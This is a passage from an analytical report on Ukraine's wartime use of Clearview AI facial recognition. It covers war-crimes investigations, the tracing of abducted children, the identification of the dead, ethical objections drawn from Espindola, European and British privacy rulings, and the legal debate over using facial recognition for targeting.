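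Clearview poses less risk to people who have lost their documents. According to Ton-That, the National Police said it had identified more than 1,000 such citizens. Most of them can give their name, so the officer only has to check whether the pages Clearview finds support it, and a wrong match will usually be obvious to both. Police also identified a missing man who remembered nothing about himself, so his relatives would have had to catch any mistake.

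### A suspect in Bucha

On 2 May 2022, Prosecutor General Iryna Venediktova named Sergei Kolotsei, a unit commander in Russia's National Guard, as the first suspect in the killings in Bucha, a town near Kyiv. She accused him of killing four unarmed men on 18 March and torturing another man on 29 March. *Bucha murders* (Balachuk, 2022) reports that the prosecutors' evidence included facial recognition and the torture victim's testimony.

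The investigation used a video of Russian soldiers at a courier's office in Mazyr, Belarus, sending home goods looted in Ukraine. Witnesses to the murders recognised one of the perpetrators in the video, according to NV's *Ukraine's prosecutors name first suspect in Bucha massacre* (2022). Slashdot's *How Ukraine Uses Facial Recognition Technology to Identify Dead Russian Soldiers* quotes a CNN report from that month on what is almost certainly the same case, though CNN did not name the soldier. Prosecutors told CNN that facial recognition had identified him first. A Ukrainian who said the soldier had tortured him then identified him too. Ruslan Kravchenko, the chief regional prosecutor, said his staff had shown photographs to witnesses and victims. None of these reports names the software, so it is unclear whether it was Clearview.

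The witnesses are important because they had seen the killer themselves, whereas the detective who checked the match in Fargo had only the same photographs to compare. The witnesses can say that the man in the video was at the killings, but they had no obvious way of knowing his name. If the name came from the face search, recognising him in the video doesn't confirm it.

Investigators could check the identification by showing witnesses pictures from Kolotsei's profile mixed with pictures of men who look like him, or by finding the sender's details at the courier's office. Kravchenko did not say which photographs the witnesses saw, or whether they included other men. If investigators showed them only the face the software had picked, the witnesses may have merely recognised a resemblance.

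Kolotsei called the accusations slander, saying that he did not serve in the National Guard and that anyone can send a parcel from a post office. RFE/RL's *Ukrainian Prosecutor Identifies Russian Soldier Suspected Of Killing Civilians In Bucha* reported that prosecutors had notified him that he was a suspect, but that Venediktova's announcement did not mention formal charges. The May 2022 reports do not describe any further steps in the case.

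In another case, CNN obtained footage of Russian soldiers shooting two civilians in the back at a car dealership, and prosecutors named one of the soldiers as Nikolay Sokovikov. Mediaite reported that officials would not reveal exactly how they had identified him, although they were using facial recognition in other cases. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukraine identifies Russian soldier accused of shooting two civilians* (2022) reports that when Radio Liberty contacted Sokovikov, he confirmed that he was visible in parts of the video. His statement is much better confirmation of his identity than a similarity score, though it doesn't establish what he did.

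Face searches were only one part of these investigations. RFE/RL reported that by 2 May 2022 Ukraine's security service had identified almost 900 soldiers and 100 collaborators whom it suspected of crimes against civilians in the Kyiv region. The service's investigators had questioned about 7,000 witnesses.

Ton-That told The Record that people would think twice about committing war crimes if it became easy to identify them. Tymchenko told Bergengruen that Russian troops had begun to wear masks even in the summer heat because they knew that Ukraine could identify them. If he is right, some soldiers made the technology less useful by covering their faces. But soldiers have other reasons to wear masks, and Tymchenko offered no evidence that the troops behaved better.

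### Militia members, collaborators and drug dealers

Ukrainian prosecutors responsible for Crimea used Clearview to identify low-ranking members of the Crimean Self-Defence, an armed militia that helped Russia occupy the peninsula in 2014. The prosecutors have no access to Crimea and for years could not verify who these members were. In one month with Clearview, they identified 70 of them and gathered evidence about them, according to a press release from the Prosecutor General's Office. Clearview paid for Police1 to republish the release as *Clearview AI expands its cooperation with the Prosecutor General’s Office of Ukraine* (2023).

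Igor Ponochovnyi, who heads the Crimean prosecutor's office, told Bergengruen that the number was above 70, and that the matches let the authorities arrest these men when they entered Ukrainian territory. Neither source gives a number of arrests or convictions. A picture of a man in a militia's uniform is fairly good evidence that he belonged to it, but proving that he committed a particular crime would take more evidence.

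The State Bureau of Investigation used Clearview on Ukrainian business owners who kept working with Russian companies after the invasion. Andrii Kulalayev, head of its IT department, mentioned these cases to Bergengruen without saying what happened to the suspects. A face search may find a Ukrainian in a photograph on a Russian website, but a prosecutor would still need to show what business the two sides did.

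Kulalayev also said that by November 2023 the bureau had used Clearview to identify drug dealers and in other cases unrelated to the war. He called it "an integral part of our work".

### Finding children in Russian family photographs

Ponochovnyi's office also searched for Ukrainian children whom Russians had taken from orphanages and temporary shelters. Investigators run a missing child's picture through Clearview, which looks for the same face in photographs from Russian social media. A match may be a family snapshot, and the page where it was posted can show who the adoptive parents are and where they live. Ponochovnyi told Bergengruen that his office had identified 198 missing children this way, confirmed that they were in Russia or Russian-occupied territory, and identified their adoptive parents.

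Some of these 198 children may not have crossed a border after the full-scale invasion. The April 2023 press release from the Prosecutor General's Office says the same office had located 150 orphans and children without parental care who had remained in Crimea in 2014 and "could potentially be deported" to Russia. If the later total includes them, it counts some children who had not been deported when prosecutors found them. Bergengruen describes the children as abducted and taken across the border to live with Russian families, which may be true of only some of them.

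Neither Ponochovnyi nor the press release says how many of the children found have returned home. The search may still have been worthwhile, because it can give relatives news and produce evidence for a prosecution. Ton-That said border guards had identified 50 people involved in kidnapping children. Children's faces change quickly, so an old orphanage photograph may no longer resemble the child. A mistaken match could give a family false hope or lead prosecutors to accuse the wrong parents, so each match needs other evidence, such as a date of birth or a relative who recognises the child.

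Tracing missing children is probably Ukraine's most valuable use of Clearview on living people. The children are in places Ukrainian investigators cannot visit, and the Russian families have posted pictures of them.

### The plans of April 2023

Ton-That visited Kyiv in April 2023 and met officials from several of the agencies that used his software. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of military intelligence, gave him an award for his "volunteer services" to the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, according to Police1's *Hoan Ton-That, CEO of Clearview AI, presented with an award*. On 13 April Fedorov posted a photograph of himself with Ton-That on Telegram and wrote that Clearview was ready to help build Ukraine's digital infrastructure. He named customs and banking as areas where the government could make more use of the company's technology.

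Ton-That told Ukrinform that they had also discussed security and smart city systems, and that the company might use Ukraine as a test site for new products. He thought facial recognition could one day speed up passport control. These plans would have extended the software's use from investigators searching for one person after an incident to customs posts or banks checking everyone who came through. In the same interview, Ton-That cited the limit to searches for one person after an incident as the reason Clearview was not a tool of total surveillance.

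There is no public evidence that Clearview built such a system for Ukrainian customs or banks. Seven months after the announcement, Ton-That was still considering opening an office in Kyiv.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

The most recent public counts of agencies, users and searches date from November 2023, when Clearview was still providing the service for free. It is not publicly known whether Ukraine still uses it, which agencies have access or whether any of them now pays.

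This doesn't mean that Ukraine has stopped using Clearview. Asked in 2022 how the government would use it, Fedorov said that "most of these use cases would not be public", Biometric Update reported. Because the service is free, there is also no purchase contract for journalists to find. Agencies that called the software integral to their work in 2023 had little reason to give it up while the war continued, so more likely than not they still use it. But the evidence for this is old, and Fedorov and Ton-That, who announced the expansion, have both left the posts they held then.

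Clearview was still operating in October 2026, when it was fighting a British privacy fine. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company argued an order to delete data could end its business. Any Ukrainian agency that still depends on Clearview could therefore lose access because of the British case.

### Ukraine's own records and its own dead

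In September 2025 Ukraine's Cabinet approved a pilot project that uses facial recognition to identify its own war dead. The main difficulty was identifying the bodies of soldiers and police officers that Ukraine had recovered from Russia, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Fallen Ukrainian soldiers to be identified using biometric data* (2025). One transfer that month returned 1,000 bodies. DNA analysis is slow and does not always produce a result.

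Under the pilot, staff photograph and fingerprint each body. According to Biometric Update's *Ukraine deploys biometrics at the border, on the battlefield*, they enter both records into the state's biometric identification system and the Interior Ministry's fingerprint database, which automatically check them against existing records. Investigators receive the results. The systems cover more than 26.6 million citizens and foreigners. The project also provides for fingerprinting soldiers and police officers going into combat, solely to find the missing and identify the dead.

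Reports on the pilot do not mention Clearview, and the pilot's method avoids some of Clearview's problems. A match in a state database leads to an official record instead of a web page that may belong to somebody else. Fingerprints add a second test that does not depend on the face, which helps when a body is returned weeks or months after death. The relatives are usually in Ukraine or in contact with it, so investigators can ask them for DNA.

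The smaller collection also produces fewer false matches. At the invented rate of one in ten million comparisons, a search of two billion images returned about 200 wrong faces. With one picture for each of 26.6 million people, the same rate gives fewer than three:

26,600,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 2.66

The disadvantage is that the state can find only people whose details it already holds, which rules out most Russian soldiers.

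In March 2022 Fedorov told Reuters that Ukraine was not using Clearview to identify its own dead. That may have been true at the time, but later that year The Record reported that investigators were using the software to identify both Russian and Ukrainian dead. Ton-That told Ukrinform that the National Police had used it on bodies found without papers after Ukraine liberated some of its regions.

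The pilot was due to run for one year from October 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *MFA coordinates 4 government-approved pilot projects, one of which is classified* (2026). In January 2026 the Interior Ministry listed the project in a reply to the agency but did not say how many bodies had been identified. By then a group of members of parliament had proposed a resolution telling the government not to use such pilots to regulate matters that the constitution reserves for legislation.

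## Whether war justifies the loss of privacy and the risk of later abuse

In a 2023 essay, the researcher Juan Espindola asks whether a country under attack may use a tool like Clearview. He makes the best case he can for it and then considers three objections. He rejects the objection that face searches invade privacy. He accepts the objections that the technology could be abused after the war and that Ukraine used it to put psychological pressure on soldiers' families.

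### The case for using it

Espindola treats the searches as counterintelligence and judges them by the philosopher Cécile Fabre's theory of espionage. Fabre argues that a state may spy to protect people's fundamental rights, and that a state under unjustified attack may spy on its attacker in self-defence. She holds that the spying must be effective, necessary and proportionate to the threat.

His main example of preventing threats is Lviv, a city near the Polish border whose population grew by about 400,000 in the first month of the war. He writes that Ukrainian intelligence broke up 20 sabotage groups there that month and arrested 350 suspected saboteurs, thanks in part to facial recognition. He finds the case for scanning faces at checkpoints compelling because saboteurs who mix with refugees can tell Russia what to attack.

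The danger was real, but the example is weak evidence that Clearview reduced it. The 350 were suspects, and Espindola doesn't say how many of them a face search identified or how many turned out to be saboteurs. The Ministry of Defence didn't begin using Clearview until 12 March, more than halfway through that first month. Fabre's test also requires the searches to be necessary, and ordinary police work might have caught some of the same people.

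Ton-That and Ukrainian officials argue that the software saves lives. They may be right, but prevented attacks are hard to count, so the claim depends heavily on their word.

The second justification is that identifying war criminals makes prosecution possible and may deter others. Espindola expects the deterrent effect to be modest.

The third concerns the families of the dead. Espindola uses the psychologist Pauline Boss's idea of "ambiguous loss", the state of people who don't know what happened to a missing relative. They cannot finish grieving, and their mental health and relationships suffer. He argues that relatives have a right to recover soldiers' bodies, even if the soldiers fought in an unjust war, and that software that speeds up recovery helps to protect this right. He recognises that the argument depends on accurate matches.

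### What VKontakte users owe Ukraine

The people whose pictures Clearview took from VKontakte never agreed to let a foreign government search those pictures. The company copies only public pages, but some of its outside suppliers ignore websites' instructions to automated visitors, according to findings recorded in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), a ruling by Britain's Upper Tribunal. Espindola takes the loss of privacy seriously because people who cannot control information about themselves are less free to plan their lives or to protest.

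He still thinks Ukraine can justify the surveillance. Following Fabre, he weighs the harm it causes, which he considers moderate, against the much greater harm he thinks it could prevent.

Espindola also argues, more controversially, that Russians may owe Ukraine some of their privacy. This is easiest to argue for people the philosopher Avia Pasternak calls "wrongful beneficiaries", who knowingly seek a benefit from wrongdoing when they could easily refuse it, such as someone in Russia who buys goods looted from Ukraine. Espindola then extends the argument to Russians who gain nothing from the war. They still help to sustain it by paying taxes, even if they have little choice, and many people accept that this justifies burdening them with economic sanctions. It could also justify some loss of privacy.

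This second argument doesn't fit Clearview's database well. VKontakte's users include children, emigrants and opponents of the war, and the network was very popular in Ukraine until the government blocked it in 2017. Even if every VKontakte user owed Ukraine something, the argument would cover only about a fifth of the images that Clearview searched in 2022. Clearview also built its database before the full-scale invasion, to sell searches mostly to American police, so a debt to Ukraine can't justify the company's copying of the pictures, even if it might justify Ukrainian officials' searches of them.

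Comparing the harms gives a more persuasive case for the searches. For almost everyone in the database, a Ukrainian search means only that software compares their face with another and rules it out as a match. The serious harm falls on the few people it wrongly returns as possible matches. A search that could find an abducted child is probably worth that risk if investigators check the result properly.

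This argument justifies individual searches, but the privacy objection is also about the existence of Clearview's database. Ukraine didn't create the database and couldn't have ended it by refusing the company's offer, but it did give Clearview its public endorsement.

### How a wartime tool could outlast the war

Espindola's second objection is a slippery slope argument that an acceptable use now may lead to an unacceptable one later. Following Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who have written on the ethics of facial recognition, he holds that such an argument is reasonable only if it explains what would cause the first use to lead to the second. He fears that Ukraine will eventually use the technology to spy on innocent citizens, or that private groups with unclear aims will get hold of it. This is a form of function creep, the spread of a tool to purposes that people did not agree to when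 they accepted it.

Espindola first describes normalisation, in which people who get used to a technology such as security cameras may stop noticing the privacy they have lost. War could strengthen this effect, because few things improve a technology's image more than helping a country resist an invasion. People at war also have little power to refuse the technology and may come to prefer what they can't avoid. To the objection that citizens know the difference between wartime sacrifices and normal life, Espindola replies that after an invasion they may exaggerate the remaining threat from the enemy and underestimate the danger of the technology.

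Campaigners made the same point about Clearview. Privacy International, a British charity, criticised the company for using the war to repair its reputation, and an activist whom Espindola quotes said such firms were "eager to exploit the humanitarian crisis in Ukraine". Ton-That's remark that people appreciate the technology only in a crisis gives this criticism some support. But the company's motive doesn't make it wrong to use the technology to search for a missing child. The publicity failed to win over European regulators, who kept ruling against Clearview after 2022. Its effect on the Ukrainian public, which matters most to Espindola's argument, is harder to judge.

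Wartime use could also lead to later abuse because the authorities may be reluctant to give the tool up. Espindola expected its use to spread after the war, but this began during the war, when the State Bureau of Investigation used Clearview on drug dealers. Catching drug dealers is legitimate police work, though, and very different from the political surveillance he fears. Tetiana Avdieieva of Digital Security Lab Ukraine, a digital rights organisation, has raised the more serious possibility that the authorities could use the technology to watch activists.

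Whether that happens depends on Espindola's third mechanism, weak institutions. He cites Michael Skerker, who argues that it is less dangerous for intelligence agencies to collect communications metadata in states with a strong rule of law and high standards of public service. Espindola doubts that Ukraine will have enough of either right after a destructive war, when rebuilding and security will take priority.

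### Can Clearview stop abuse?

Clearview can close an agency's account, although Ton-That said it would do so only for egregious abuse. Espindola thinks this is inadequate. He points to NSO Group, the maker of the Pegasus spyware, as evidence that companies' assurances are unreliable. He also objects to letting a company decide what counts as egregious, since voters cannot replace it as they can a government.

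According to findings in the Upper Tribunal ruling, Clearview keeps the pictures its clients upload, with details such as the date and time of each search, but its employees can't access the pictures. This protects the people pictured from curious staff, but it also means that an employee reviewing an account could not see that an officer had uploaded the face of a journalist or a protester. The required case number would not help much, since the officer could invent a plausible reason.

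Even if Clearview discovered abuse, closing an agency's account would also stop that agency's searches for missing children and war crimes suspects. Clearview would have a further reason to hesitate because it benefits from Ukraine's endorsement. Cutting off access is a last resort against abuse that somebody else has already exposed. Routine protection would have to come from Ukrainian courts, an independent regulator or parliament.

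### Families as a means of pressure

Finally, Espindola objects to sending or publishing pictures of dead soldiers to distress their relatives, which he considers psychological warfare. In just war theory, a person becomes liable to defensive harm by contributing to an unjust threat. A soldier who invades Ukraine contributes to such a threat, but his mother may have done little or nothing to encourage the war.

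Espindola uses a distinction from the philosopher Seth Lazar between two ways of targeting people. An army that shoots an invading soldier is removing a threat that he poses. A government that distresses the soldier's mother so that she will protest is using her suffering to gain something it could not get otherwise. Espindola accepts that ordinary Russians may have to lose some privacy to help end the war, but not that Ukraine may attack them psychologically.

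A defender could reply that news of a death always causes distress, and that a government may tell the truth even if it also hopes for a political effect. That is a good defence of sending a message without a photograph, but a poor defence of sending an unrequested picture of the corpse. Espindola's claim that the practice is a flagrant violation of the Geneva Conventions is less certain, since Graf and Neumann found no rule in the Conventions that expressly covers contacting the enemy's families.

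He objects to the message, and would object just the same if officials had found the soldier's name in his passport. His objection is therefore no reason to stop using Clearview at checkpoints or in criminal cases.

Espindola's overall verdict is inconsistent. Before he discusses the objections, he writes that the two he accepts make the use of facial recognition in war "impermissible", but he ends by writing that whether the benefits outweigh the risks after the war must be "decided contextually". The second verdict fits his arguments better. They support a firm rule against using families as a means of pressure, but the danger of later abuse depends on which agency uses the technology, for what purpose and under what controls.

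### European fines that nobody has collected

European law is much clearer about Clearview's database than about Ukraine's use of it. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined the company nearly €100 million in total for breaking the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The European Data Protection Board's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) records that Austria's regulator also found violations and ordered Clearview to erase the complainant's data.

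Clearview had not paid any of the EU fines by April 2025, and there was no sign that it had obeyed the orders to delete Europeans' data, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025). The company has no known offices or assets in the EU for regulators to seize, and no treaty makes American courts collect such fines. Greece tried to deliver its decision to fine Clearview €20 million through its consulate in New York, but no one from the company came to receive it. A Greek official told Solomon, "We don't expect to get the payment."

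Clearview replies that it has no customers or place of business in the EU and that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. Ton-That also said the company could not delete French residents' data, because a photograph doesn't show where someone lives or their citizenship. But in a Hamburg case, the company claimed to have deleted some data.

Regulators and campaigners have looked for other ways to put pressure on Clearview. The Dutch authority has investigated whether the company's directors are personally liable, and has warned Dutch organisations that they could face penalties for using the service. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, who could be jailed, particularly if they travel to Europe. Noyb said Clearview was still ignoring the EU decisions and had never challenged them in court.

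### The British appeal

In May 2022 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, fined Clearview £7,552,800 and issued an enforcement notice over its use of British residents' pictures. Clearview challenged the decision, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the regulator had no power to make it. The tribunal accepted that British law could reach a foreign company like Clearview, but decided that the company's work for foreign law enforcement and security agencies was exempt.

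The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision on 6 October 2025. It held that the exemption covers activities that states have reserved for themselves, and that a private company doesn't qualify for it just because its clients are foreign governments. It also held that "behavioural monitoring", which brings a foreign company within the law's reach, can include automatically collecting and sorting people's data for others to use later, even if nobody is actively watching them.

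The case then moved to the Court of Appeal, which scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. One question is whether serving foreign state clients takes Clearview outside the law, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026). Privacy International has intervened against the company. Its programme director, Tom West, argued after the earlier ruling that agencies could otherwise outsource intrusive work to firms beyond the law's reach (Privacy International, *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR*).

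The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If Clearview wins on that question, working for governments such as Ukraine's will help shield it from British privacy law. If it loses the appeal, the First-tier Tribunal must still decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was justified, so Clearview would not have to pay immediately.

These cases don't decide whether Ukraine acted lawfully. They also do little to help the Russians in the database, because the laws protect people in the EU and Britain. An enforceable order to delete British faces could still threaten the service Ukraine uses, if Clearview really can't separate one country's residents from another's.

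### Ukraine's unfinished data protection law

Bill 8153, which would replace Ukraine's 2010 data protection law, dates from October 2022 and would bring Ukrainian rules closer to the GDPR, according to the law firm Linklaters. World Law Group's *Ukraine Moving Toward GDPR-Size Penalties* (2025) reports that parliament passed it at first reading on 20 November 2024. In June 2026 parliament was still preparing it for a second reading, according to the Ukrainian article *Зйомку на вулиці можуть заборонити* (2026).

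Ukraine's system for supervising data protection is also unfinished. The human rights ombudsman currently does this work, but ZMINA's *Ukraine to establish new personal data protection agency* quotes a speaker who said the role is "not a natural one" for the office. The ombudsman initiated 35 criminal proceedings over privacy violations in 2025, so the office has some power. A separate bill, 6177, would create an independent commission to oversee data protection.

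Avdieieva has also connected the use of Clearview to Ukraine's hopes of joining the EU. As a candidate, Ukraine has to align its laws with the EU's, and several member states have found Clearview's database illegal. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping, although it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. That exemption might cover a Ukrainian army unit, but it would not cover police investigating a drug dealer.

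EU membership would also make enforcement easier. European regulators have struggled to enforce the rules against Clearview, which is based in New York, but a Ukrainian regulator could act against a police force in Kyiv. The EU has separate rules for police use of personal data, so copying the GDPR alone would not determine when officers may search for a face. *European Union and Council of Europe Standards on the Protection and Processing* (June 2026), by the Research Service of the Verkhovna Rada, sets out those standards for Ukraine's parliament.

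### From identifying people to attacking them

Some authors fear that weapons will use facial recognition to find people to kill, a worse form of function creep than police surveillance. *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law* (Rosenzweig and Pacholska, 2025) argues that international humanitarian law does not forbid this in itself. Legality depends on whether the target is lawful and whether the attackers have done everything feasible to check.

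In a war between uniformed armies, soldiers are lawful targets because they are soldiers, so an attacker rarely needs their names. Rosenzweig and Pacholska therefore expect armies to use facial recognition mainly to kill chosen individuals, including civilians who take a direct part in the fighting. A one-to-many search could pick out a known fighter in a crowd, and a one-to-one comparison could confirm that a drone has found the intended target.

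Clearview already performs an early step in this process when it links a soldier's face to his name. It doesn't show where he is now, so it would be more useful for deciding whom to look for than for finding him. An army would need other intelligence, such as a phone signal or drone footage, to carry out the attack.

Rosenzweig and Pacholska see no obvious violation of the law if a false match leads an army to attack the wrong enemy soldier. If the person attacked is a civilian, the attack may be unlawful, especially if the army should have known that the software was unreliable. They note that error rates can reach 20% or more with poor photographs.

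They consider human confirmation the main safeguard for now. They see no legal difference between an attack that a commander orders as soon as the software reports a match and one that a drone carries out by itself. But they argue that once software recognises faces better than people do in field conditions, there will be no logical reason to prefer human confirmation. They put human accuracy at 97.53%.

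That figure is a poor basis for deciding when to drop human review. People's accuracy also depends on the picture, and a person can consider evidence other than the face, such as a uniform, a weapon or an informant's report. Without that evidence, a person checking the match can repeat the software's mistake, as happened in Fargo.

Rosenzweig and Pacholska mention Ukraine only as a country that uses facial recognition to identify the dead and prisoners, and write that little is known about the use of the technology for targeting anywhere. Ukrainian officials have also described searches for travellers and criminal suspects, but those accounts do not involve choosing people to attack. An army would have good reason to keep targeting methods secret, so the officials' silence is only weak evidence that Ukraine hasn't used facial recognition this way.

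If Ukraine did use facial recognition to select targets, lists of suspected war criminals would be an obvious place to start. A suspect who is still fighting is a lawful target like any other soldier. If he has left the army and no longer takes part in the war, killing him for suspected crimes in Bucha would be punishment without trial. Rosenzweig and Pacholska warn that targeting people by identity can blur the line between stopping a present threat and punishing a past act.
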